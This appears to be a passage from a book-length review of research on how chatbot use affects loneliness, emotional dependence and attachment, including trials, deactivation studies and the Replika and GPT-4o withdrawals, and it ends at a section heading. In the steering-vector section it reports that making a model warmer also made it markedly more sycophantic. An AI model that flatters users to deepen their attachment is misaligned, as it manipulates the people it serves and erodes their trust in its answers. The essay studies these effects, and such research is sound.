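*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day but let them continue for as long as they liked. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they wanted. In a parallel study, OpenAI analysed the conversations of ordinary users.

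The three modes and three kinds of conversation made nine groups of about 109 people. Varying both in one trial let the researchers use everyone to compare the modes, because each mode had the same mix of conversation types. Each mode had about 327 people. The researchers used questionnaires like those already described to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

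In March 2025, the researchers reported that voice chatbots appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier but less dependent. Many people still associate these results with the trial, but the revised paper from October 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, no longer reports them. It reports no significant effect of either the mode or the kind of conversation on any of the four outcomes.

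A trial of this design offers many opportunities for a false alarm. Comparing each voice with text, and each restricted subject with free choice, gives four comparisons. With four outcomes, there are 16. If nothing had any effect and the 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold would be:

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

The outcomes are related, so the real chance is somewhat lower, but checking whether each effect also depends on daily use adds more tests. Small effects that appear in one analysis of such data and disappear in another are weak evidence.

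Even with the revised result, the trial could have missed small differences between the effects of voice and text. With 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.22, and adjusting for each person's score at the start would raise that chance. A large average effect of voice on loneliness or dependence would probably have shown up.

### Heavy use and worse outcomes

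The finding that remained after the revision was that participants who chose to use their chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever chatbot they had. This is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers randomised only the mode and the kind of conversation, while participants decided for themselves how long to talk.

The finding is therefore a correlation, with the same uncertainty about cause as in any survey. Adjusting for how lonely someone was on the first day reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't account for a participant whose relationship ended on day ten and who then became lonelier and started spending an hour each evening with the chatbot.

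To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use. They could limit one group to five minutes a day and pay another to talk to the AI for an hour a day. Even then, an hour of paid conversation may affect people differently from an hour they can't bring themselves to cut short.

### The problem with holding time constant

The March results on voice had another weakness. Fang and colleagues had adjusted them for the time each person spent with the chatbot, in effect comparing people who had used text and voice for equally long, but the mode changed how long people talked. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice, or about two hours and nearly three hours over 28 days.

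Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engaging voice lowers dependence by 0.10 points for any given length of use, and that each extra minute a day raises it by 0.05 points. An analysis that holds time constant would credit the voice with the whole reduction of 0.10. But people who get the voice also talk for 1.81 minutes longer, so the total effect on them is:

−0.10 + (1.81 × 0.05) ≈ −0.01

The voice would make almost no difference to the people who used it. The total effect is usually what matters to a company deciding whether to offer voice, or to a regulator asking what it does to users, because users who get the voice will also spend the extra minutes.

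Holding time constant can also make a chatbot appear to have an effect when it has none. Imagine that half the participants in each group are lonely and score 3 on a loneliness scale, the other half score 2, and neither the text chatbot nor the voice chatbot changes anyone's score. With text, the lonely half chat for six minutes a day and the others for three. Voice is more fun, so everyone who gets it chats for six minutes. Both the text group and the voice group average 2.5. But if researchers compare only the people who chatted for six minutes, the text users are all lonely and average 3, while the voice users still average 2.5, so voice seems to have reduced loneliness by half a point.

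This happens because the chatbot affects how long people talk to it. Adjusting for traits people had before the trial, such as age or initial loneliness, is safe and makes the estimate more precise. But adjusting for something that happened afterwards partly undoes the random assignment, because people who talk for six minutes by text are a different sort of people from those who talk for six minutes by voice. Researchers can separately estimate how much of an effect comes through longer use, with further assumptions, but they should report the unadjusted comparison first.

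### No group without a chatbot

Every participant in the MIT trial used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether the chatbot caused a rise or fall in average loneliness across all nine groups over the month. If loneliness had fallen, the chatbot might have helped, but the weather might also have improved, or people might have joined the study when they were unusually low and recovered as they would have done anyway. Some people also feel better because somebody asks them every week how they are.

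The trial had no comparison group that answered the same questionnaires over the same month without using the chatbot. The similar outcomes for text and voice could therefore mean that both helped, both harmed or neither had any effect.

### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues' trial, published in December 2025, supplied several of the measures discussed earlier, including the comparison of liking with wanting. Its main innovation was how the team controlled the chatbot. They wanted to vary relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning displays of personality, feeling and personal interest that invite a social bond, the way a drug trial varies a dose.

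The obvious way to make a chatbot warmer is to tell it to be warm in its instructions. But a participant can undo this by asking it to behave differently, and it is difficult to write instructions for exactly half as much warmth. The researchers used a steering vector instead. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations while the model is running:

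*steered activations* = *normal activations* + *λ* × *steering vector*

The multiplier *λ* (lambda) sets the strength and direction of the vector. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 the full vector pushes it towards warmth, and at −1 the reversed vector pushes it towards formality and distance.

Kirk and colleagues found the vector using about 16,000 examples written by language models. Each example paired a relationship-seeking reply with a distant reply to the same message. A training program adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. The team applied the vector to a middle layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internal numbers are available to anyone. They could not have done this with a model such as ChatGPT, because outsiders have access only to its replies.

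They then checked that changing *λ* had the intended effect. In a preliminary experiment, 297 people judged that the model became steadily more relationship-seeking as *λ* rose, while its replies remained about as coherent. The researchers also simulated users who told the chatbot halfway through a conversation to act like a close friend, or more like a tool. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, whereas models given only written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points.

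Over the range of *λ* used in the trial, the model's results on most of 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities stayed within 2% to 5% of normal. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at *λ* = −1.5 to 88.6% at *λ* = +1.5, two settings slightly outside the trial's range. A participant with a warmer chatbot therefore probably had a more flattering one as well. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery alone makes people trust a chatbot more and want to return to it, so some of the effects of "warmth" in this trial may be effects of flattery.

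### How the trial worked

The team recruited 2,028 British adults for the main study, matching the census on age, sex and ethnicity. It randomly assigned each person to one of five settings of the dial (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1). It also randomised whether people talked about their emotional and personal life or debated government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. This made 20 combinations, with around 400 people at each setting.

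For each short weekday conversation, participants picked a subject from a menu of 25, then rated the chatbot afterwards. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. The researchers gave a separate group of 1,506 people a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and surveyed them again about a month later. Each person in this group was randomly assigned to one of the same settings, so the researchers could see which effects of warmth appeared after one conversation and which appeared only after many.

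Dropout can bias a long trial, for example if people who dislike a cold chatbot leave and only those who like it remain to rate it. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one session in the main study, 91% completed the last one, and dropout did not differ between the versions. Ordinary interest only partly explains the low dropout, because participants received £12 an hour plus bonuses for finishing each week, and in one of their weekly tasks they discussed with the chatbot whether they would continue with the study.

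Most of the published comparisons set the two warm versions (+0.5 and +1) against the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). Kirk and colleagues had less confidence in the middle setting because users could change the unsteered model's manner through conversation. The comparison is sound, but it is between a chatbot steered to befriend users and one steered to keep its distance. A company that made its normal assistant somewhat warmer would be making a smaller change, which might have smaller effects.

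### Fading appeal and growing attachment

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

It would be natural to assume that people had grown tired of the warm chatbots, but this explains only about half of the change. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Over the 19 intervals between the first session and the last, that makes:

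19 × 0.17 ≈ 3.2 points lost by the warm versions

19 × 0.19 ≈ 3.6 points gained by the cold versions

The table shows how the warm versions compared with the cold ones on several measures. All are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold, on average | Change during the four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The gap stayed about the same |
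| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, slightly faster for warm ones |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, slightly faster for warm ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

Boredom with the study is an unlikely explanation for the first row, because it would probably also have changed the helpfulness ratings in the second. People found the warm and cold versions about equally useful from beginning to end.

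Separation distress, the sadness in the third row, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, perhaps partly because the study was about to end. The more informative result is that it rose faster at warmer settings, because every version ended at the same point. The extra rise was 0.61 points a week for each full step of *λ*, so over three weeks the gap between the warmest and coldest versions would grow by about:

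0.61 × 2 × 3 ≈ 3.7 points

This change is modest and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). The evidence that warm chatbots produce more attachment on average is much stronger than the evidence that the difference keeps growing.

Growing attachment alongside fading excitement isn't always a bad sign, since many good marriages follow the same pattern. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, but they are concerned because participants felt less understood over time (fourth row of the table). In a deepening relationship, people should feel more understood.

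People's intention to seek AI companionship also seemed to depend on repeated use. After a month, people who had repeatedly used the warm versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek it than those who had used the cold ones. In the single-session group, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, which was not significant. A significant effect in only one group doesn't prove that the two effects differ, but it fits the idea that one pleasant conversation has little lasting effect.

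Developers commonly ask people to compare replies or rate short conversations, then train chatbots to produce the kind of reply those people prefer. In this trial, such ratings on the first day would have shown an advantage for warmth almost three times as large as the one that remained four weeks later. They would also have missed the attachment, which takes time to develop.

### More warmth is not always more effective

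With five settings of *λ*, the researchers could draw a dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes with the dose, in this case *λ*. Attachment, engagement, and the wish for future companionship were all highest at +0.5 and lower at +1, the warmest setting. People seemed to find the warmest version excessive, perhaps because it displayed a lot of emotion and claimed to have had life experiences.

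The team described the curve with an equation of this form:

*rating* = *a* + *b*₁*λ* + *b*₂*λ*² + *b*₃*λ*³

If *b*₁ is positive and the other two weights are negative, the curve rises at first and then bends downwards. For example, with invented weights of 6, −3 and −4, the ratings at the five settings, from coldest to warmest, would be −5, −3.25, 0, +1.75 and −1 relative to the unsteered model. Users would rate the moderately warm model above the unsteered one, but the warmest model below it.

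A trial that compared only a cold version with the warmest version would have found a difference of 4 points and missed the peak. Many short experiments also compare two extremes, and a weak effect at an extreme setting doesn't guarantee that a milder version of the same behaviour has an even weaker effect.

Kirk and colleagues then estimated where real chatbots fall on this scale. They sent 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had a language model score each reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The typical model from 2025 behaved like Llama at *λ* = 0.28, a little over halfway between the unsteered model and the setting that produced the most attachment.

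That comparison should worry developers, but it is approximate. The researchers tested no setting between 0 and +0.5 or between +0.5 and +1, so the true peak could be some distance above or below +0.5. Two models with similar scores on 100 prompts may also affect people differently. A newer model may be better at judging when a personal question is welcome, and might stay appealing at a level of warmth that made Llama tiresome.

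### How many people must be exposed for one more case

Averages can hide people who react strongly, so the researchers also compared how often individuals showed signals of dependency, meaning that their liking fell while their sadness at parting grew. Overall, 23.0% of participants showed this pattern. Chance fluctuations in the ratings should affect the warm and cold groups equally, so a difference between the groups is more informative than the overall share.

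Kirk and colleagues report this difference as an odds ratio of 1.28, which means that the odds of showing the pattern were 28% higher in the warm group than in the cold group. Odds are the number of people who show the pattern divided by the number who don't, so if 20 people in 100 show it, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The share of people showing the pattern is also about 28% higher only if the pattern is rare, though many readers assume this is what the odds ratio means.

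The number needed to harm is easier to understand. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected. To calculate it, we need the share of people affected in the comparison group. Assume that 20.9% of those with a cold chatbot showed the pattern. This figure is an assumption, chosen because it fits the published odds ratio and the overall share of 23.0%. The calculation then has four steps:

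odds in the cold group = 0.209 ÷ (1 − 0.209) ≈ 0.264

odds in the warm group = 1.28 × 0.264 ≈ 0.338

share in the warm group = 0.338 ÷ (1 + 0.338) ≈ 0.253, or 25.3%

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (0.253 − 0.209) ≈ 23

So for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more shows the pattern, which matches the figure Kirk and colleagues report. About five others among the 23 would have shown it with a cold chatbot too.

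The number needed to harm depends heavily on how common the pattern is in the comparison group. If only 5% of people with a cold chatbot had shown the pattern, the same odds ratio would give 6.3% in the other group, and a number needed to harm of about 76. The figure of 23 therefore can't be assumed to hold for a different population, or for a clinical condition that is much rarer than a pattern in weekly ratings.

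The estimate is also imprecise. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase, and obtained a *p* value of 0.025. This corresponds to about 0.05 on the more usual two-sided test, which is borderline significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about zero to nearly 9 percentage points. The number needed to harm could therefore be as low as 11, or so high that warmth makes practically no difference.

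The definition of the pattern creates a further difficulty. Ratings of the warm chatbots started higher and then fell, while ratings of the cold ones rose. We would therefore expect liking to fall for more people in the warm group, and this alone could produce more cases. Suppose liking fell in 45% of the warm group and 37% of the cold group, and that 56% of such people in both groups also had rising sadness. The pattern would then appear in 25.2% and 20.7% of people, for a number needed to harm of about 22, even though the chatbot's warmth had no effect on wanting. The small extra rise in separation distress at warmer settings suggests that wanting played some part. The researchers could show how much by reporting how many people in each group had rising sadness, whether or not their liking fell.

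Emotional conversations had about the same effect as warmth, also with a number needed to harm of 23. Comparing people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to people who had political conversations with a cold one gave a number needed to harm of 11 and an odds ratio of 1.70, with considerably stronger statistical evidence (*p* = 0.002). These figures would fit shares of roughly 27% and 18% in the two groups. The combination of warmth and emotional conversation is also closer to how people use companion chatbots, so this comparison is the better reason to take the pattern seriously.

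"Harm" here still means giving a particular combination of answers, and the calculation shows how many more people would do so. These people did not necessarily lose sleep, neglect a friend or try and fail to stop, and it is unknown whether their answers predict later trouble.

### No detectable gain in health

Some attachment might have been acceptable if the warm chatbots had made people healthier or less lonely. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, then combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Loneliness contributed mainly to the social score.

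Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to be evidence that the average effect of warmth over a month was tiny. The average could be this small even if a few people were seriously harmed.

Warmth did improve people's mood while they were using the chatbot. Participants felt about 2.5 points more positive on a 100-point scale after talking to a warm version than after a cold one, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

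The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who had debated policy. The emotional conversations do not appear to have done damage, because the emotional group was about level with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, whereas the political group was 0.09 standard deviations better off than them. The researchers therefore suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed an opportunity to do something more beneficial.

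This interpretation is tentative, because participants were not randomly assigned between the one-session study and the month-long one. The paper also gives a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25 for the political group's gain of 0.09, which is so lopsided that it may contain a misprint. It is also unclear why arguing with a chatbot about government policy should improve anyone's emotional health.

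The emotional group did come to rely on the chatbot more. Their scores for acting on its advice, and for wishing they could discuss problems with it between sessions, were 7 points above the political group's after one week and 10 points above after four. They took more of the chatbot's advice but were no better off for it. Luettgau and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this trial, reported a similar finding in another 2025 paper, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*.

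Surprisingly, memory had no effect on how much participants liked their chatbot or on their health, even though they could easily tell whether the chatbot had it. Companies often promote memory as the feature that makes a companion feel personal. Among participants whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warm chatbot rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one, so people can apparently mistake a friendly manner for familiarity.

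Warmth also moved people's view of the chatbot 14 points towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. After a month, participants with warm versions were 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious and have feelings, though most participants still doubted it. A single session had no detectable effect on that belief.

### Whether companions reduce loneliness

Other researchers have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. De Freitas, who led the farewell experiments, and three co-authors make the clearest claim in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one of their experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people who used a companion daily for a week felt less lonely over that week.

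Much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of the two trials that lasted a month comes from differences in what the researchers compared and when they questioned participants. De Freitas and his co-authors compared a companion with other activities, while the month-long trials mainly compared one chatbot with another. Both sets of findings would be correct if a warm chatbot and a cold one each relieved loneliness by the same amount.

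Timing could explain the rest. A man's loneliness might be 60 out of 100 every evening, drop to 50 after he talks to an AI companion, and return to 60 by the next evening. A researcher who questioned him before and after each conversation would record a 10-point benefit every day for a week, but one who asked him at the start and end of a month how lonely he generally felt would record no change. This fits the British trial, in which people felt better after talking to the warm chatbots but their health did not improve.

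Temporary relief from loneliness can still be worth having. People don't usually judge a conversation with a friend by whether they are less lonely a month later. The relief becomes a problem if it replaces something that would have lasted, such as when someone stops going to a weekly club because the companion makes their evenings less lonely. A week is too short to detect this, and neither month-long trial was designed to detect it, because participants talked for only a few minutes a day on average.

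If the control group does nothing, a trial measures the benefit of the chatbot plus the benefit of having something to do. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied how companions affect people's social lives by assigning some participants to a companion chatbot and others to word games, which also occupy people but offer no company. This design can separate the effect of companionship from that of distraction, but with 183 participants it is likely to detect an effect only if *d* is about 0.4 or more. To detect a *d* of 0.1, a trial with two groups would need nearly 1,600 people in each.

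The month-long trials may also have included too few isolated people to measure how a companion affects them, though the effects matter most for this group. Both trials recruited adults from the general population, many of whom were not especially lonely and so could not become much less lonely. An isolated widower might gain far more from a companion than the average participant did, and might also become far more attached to it.

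Neither trial captured compulsive use. Fang and colleagues let participants decide how long to talk to the chatbot, so heavy use could occur, but they could not tell whether it was a cause or a consequence of feeling worse. Kirk and colleagues fixed the schedule, which removed that ambiguity but also prevented participants from staying up late to use the chatbot.

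## What happens when people lose access

Neither month-long trial had a group without a chatbot, so neither could show whether people would have been better off without one. Researchers could recruit people who have never used a chatbot and give one to half of them, but such people are becoming hard to find, and their first month of use may differ from that of someone who has used one for two years. Researchers could instead take the chatbot away from some existing users and compare them with others who keep it.

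Taking away access also makes dependence easier to observe. Researchers can see whether people become distressed, what or whom they turn to instead, and whether they go back early or resume their old level of use. But losing a chatbot can affect someone differently from never having had one. They may feel worse for a week after stopping, even if they would have been happier had they never started.

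### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Stanford, ran such an experiment between May and July 2026 and reported it in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 306 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319, the control group, to give them up for one day. The one day of abstinence gave both groups a similar task, which was meant to discourage controls from dropping out and to stop participants from giving the answers they thought the team wanted.

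Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group (*p* = 0.03), averaged over the surveys during those two weeks. If the two groups were equally lonely at the start, a random person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than a random person from the control group about 53% of the time. The *p* value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

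Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader wellbeing. On average, participants showed no detectable withdrawal distress and no general improvement in mood.

Face-to-face contact in the 14-day group rose by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the controls, and people in the group felt better supported. According to the paper's abstract, they also spent significantly more time socialising, but the average increase was not significant (*p* = 0.077). The gap between the groups did widen significantly from day to day. Time spent working did not change detectably.

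These results mainly concern ChatGPT replacing contact with other people, because few participants treated it as a companion. About 84% used it most often for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT has less reason to ring a relative for it, even if they feel nothing for the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this in participants' written comments, although only 7.7% mentioned asking people for things they would otherwise have asked AI. About 42% reported better social interactions, and a similar share noticed little or no change.

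The benefit was greater for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not vary with how long they used AI each day. This fits the idea that people gradually stop asking each other for help. If the heaviest users were simply the most harmed, the benefit should have risen with daily use, though participants estimated their own use and may have been wrong.

### Who took part and who stayed

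The researchers enforced abstinence with a browser extension that blocked 36 addresses of AI services. It also checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on a phone. But the team would know that someone had used a different assistant on their phone only if that person admitted it.

Among those who completed the final survey of the two weeks, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the controls had complied fully. Lapses dilute the measured effect. If the people who lapsed gained nothing, the effect on those who complied would be about:

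0.10 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations

Using the AI during the abstinence period could itself be a sign of dependence, but the compliance figures do not distinguish participants who lapsed because they craved a conversation from those who needed help with a work deadline.

By the final survey, 82 of the 319 controls (26%) had dropped out, compared with 43 of the 306 people in the 14-day group (14%), even though the controls had the easier task. Money may explain the difference, because controls earned $5.71 for complying and those in the 14-day group earned $80. If the controls who left were mostly the less lonely ones, the experiment would overstate the benefit of giving up AI, because those who remained would be lonelier than the original group; if the lonelier controls left, it would understate the benefit. A reanalysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar estimates, but such adjustments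 can only account for differences that the researchers measured.

Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the controls, by 0.16 standard deviations (*p* = 0.02). More participants had dropped out by then, and the paper reports 442 respondents in one place and 433 in another. The 14-day group also reported using AI less than the controls did, but ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference. Some people may therefore have returned to their old level of use while believing they had cut down.

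The volunteers probably included few people who were strongly dependent. The team screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and considered only the 2,895 who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who cannot bear to be without a companion would probably refuse, but a person who has repeatedly failed to stop might welcome the money and the block. Researchers could learn more by offering different amounts and recording the lowest that each person accepts. A high price would not necessarily indicate dependence, because a translator might demand $500 to protect her income.

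### Bonuses and self-set limits

The method comes from social media research, in which economists have paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram. Zhao and colleagues modelled their two groups on one of those studies. Deactivation shows what changes when people stop using a product, but not why they use it as much as they do.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song describe an experiment on smartphone social media use. They offered some participants a temporary bonus for using social media less, and gave some a tool for limiting their own future use. The bonus tests for habit, because if using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, those paid to cut down should still use it less after the payments end. The limits test for failures of self-control. People who already use an app as much as they intend to have no reason to restrict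 themselves, so participants who use it less when they can set limits had been using it more than they wanted.

Both the bonus and the limits reduced use, and the effect of the bonus continued after the payments ended. Using an economic model, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

Researchers could run the same experiment with companion chatbots. Suppose that three groups of users start at an average of 60 minutes a day and that the bonus lasts three weeks. The results might look like this:

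| Group | Minutes a day during the bonus | Minutes a day in the next three weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus or limits | 60 | 60 |
| Bonus for cutting down | 30 | 50 |
| Self-set limits, no bonus | 48 | 48 |

In these invented results, a third of the bonus group's 30-minute reduction remains after the payments stop, which suggests a habit. The limits group cuts its use by 12 minutes a day without being paid, which suggests that about a fifth of its earlier use was against its members' wishes. A habit can be harmless, but wanting to stop and being unable to is much closer to what clinicians mean by loss of control.

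The design would need some changes for chatbots. Limits should apply to companionship and not to work, which is difficult when one app serves both. The software would have to cover rival chatbots, or people could switch to another one. If users could override a limit after a short delay, researchers could count relapses, and anyone in a crisis could still reach the chatbot. People who don't think they have a problem may never set a limit, so low uptake would not prove good self-control. Researchers should also ask the bonus group what they did with the spare time, since joining a club could keep their use low even if the craving had not faded.

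### Replika's change in 2023

Researchers would struggle to justify taking an AI companion away from a devoted user just to observe the reaction, but companies regularly withdraw companions for their own reasons. Researchers can treat such a withdrawal as a natural experiment, in which an event outside their control changes people's access on a known date.

The best-known case began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of risks to minors. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, describe what followed. The company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning. Companions that had engaged in it now told users to change the subject. In late March, the company let people who had signed up before February restore the earlier version.

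The team compared 12,793 posts made on Replika forums on Reddit before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day. People also posted far more overall, so the share of negative posts rose less steeply, from about 25% to 38%. Posts containing terms linked to mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). Negativity did not rise in the same way in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates is likely to explain the rise.

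The number of people who were distressed is harder to estimate. Upset users have a reason to post, while contented users may say nothing, so the mood of a forum can worsen much more than the mood of its members. Following the same users before and after the change would reduce this problem. The program that sorted the posts also made mistakes. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the user's Replika.

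De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments in which users of AI companions imagined an update. In one experiment, 320 people read either that their companion had turned cold and rejected them or that it had not changed. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. Participants then rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the old version |
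| --- | --- | --- |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion does not change | 8 | 16 |

Participants who read that their companion had turned cold expected to mourn less if they could go back, but still more than those whose companion had not changed. When nothing had changed, offering the option to go back slightly increased expected mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. In another experiment, people also expected to mourn when the companion became more capable but now loved 600 other users too. Random assignment makes these results good evidence about cause. But participants predicted their reactions to a short description, and people who actually lose a companion may feel better or worse than they expect.

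### Retired models and other disruptions

ChatGPT users had a similar experience in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and then brought the older model back after protests. It retired GPT-4o again in February 2026 (*OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot*, The Guardian, 2026).

De Freitas and his co-authors compared the August 2025 change with the Replika one in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums and from 13% to 38% on the Replika ones. The earlier paper's figures imply that about 25% of Replika posts were negative before the change, so the size of the increase seems to depend heavily on how researchers select and classify posts. Among posts about losing an attachment, about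 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT ones also mentioned mental health.

People can protest losing a model for reasons other than attachment. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a study of 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment, and the study concluded that people protested mainly because OpenAI had forced them to switch.

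A broader comparison, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026), collected 30 disruptions on 19 platforms, from complete shutdowns to new limits on messages. Half resulted at least partly from safety concerns or outside rules, so a measure meant to protect users can also take away their companion. For the 19 disruptions with enough data, the team analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after. It used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for other events that might have changed people's mood.

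After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by about 12%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, a 12% rise in the odds would bring the figure to about 2.2%. The 95% interval for suicidal thoughts ran from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%, so it is uncertain whether those odds rose at all.

When a company removed or restricted something users relied on for the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46% compared with other disruptions. When it offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations, the odds of lonely posts rose by a further 49%, with an interval from 7% to 108%. The interval is wide because the comparison included only 19 events.

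These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical update. Except where people had lost access entirely, Do and colleagues included only events with a documented negative reaction, so they left out updates that nobody minded. The programs that detected distress could also misclassify posts. For example, a program trained on posts about suicide might count some posts as suicidal because users wrote that a company had "killed" their companion. Disruptions that damaged the relationship more were followed by grief language that was more intense but also expressed more positive emotion, which suggests that the measures are imperfect.

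Studies of shutdowns also show what people do after losing a chatbot. Do and colleagues summarise research by Jaime Banks on 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed after about a week's notice. Many described the closure as a death and tried to rebuild their companion on another platform. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) report in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of 14 studies, that some users instead avoid all chatbots after losing one. Rebuilding a companion resembles a relapse, but it may also be a reasonable way to keep something valuable. To tell which it is, researchers would need to know whether the person had wanted to stop.

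### What grief can and cannot show

Grief over losing a chatbot shows that the bond mattered to the person, and it may be a sign of emotional dependence, but it does not show that the chatbot was doing harm before the loss. People also grieve when good marriages end, and De Freitas and his co-authors found that Replika users expected to mourn a pet more than their Replika.

Users can also grieve for a chatbot they know is not a real person. Banks told Scientific American that the Soulmate users she spoke to knew this, but considered their feelings about the connection real. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them vulnerable to the company's decisions.

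The way a company ends a service can itself cause distress. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, an article on mental health apps, describes distress after a service is suddenly withdrawn as a possibly normal response and a matter of consumer protection. It discusses grief separately from addiction withdrawal symptoms. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when warned in advance that an AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached. A warning does not change how healthy the earlier relationship was, so at least part of the distress must come from how it ended.

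How people fare later is more informative than how they react in the first week. Suppose two women each rate their wellbeing at 50 out of 100 and then lose their AI companions. Both fall to 40 in the first week. Three months later, one has risen to 60, sleeps better and sees her friends again, while the other is still at 42 and has found nobody else to talk to. The first woman was probably better off without her companion, and the second had lost something that helped her. A lack of grief also doesn't show that an app was harmless, since a user who had been trying to give it up for a year might feel only relief when it closes.

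Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using only posts from the two weeks after a shutdown. They need to measure users before the loss and for months afterwards, and compare them with a group that kept access. Character.AI created a possible comparison in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. Users who had just turned 18 kept their access, while those a few months younger lost it. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so a lasting difference in sleep, loneliness or schoolwork would be good evidence of how the chatbot had been affecting users. Many teenagers give false ages online, so researchers would need to verify participants' ages and check who had lost access.

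## Studying people who use released products

Companies' records of everyday chatbot use include the heavy and distressed users whom trials seldom recruit. Researchers can search these records, survey users, follow the same users for a year, or run an experiment on the live product. Except in live experiments, users decide how to use the chatbot, so a link between a kind of use and a harm may come from existing differences between users rather than from the use itself.

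### How OpenAI searched its logs

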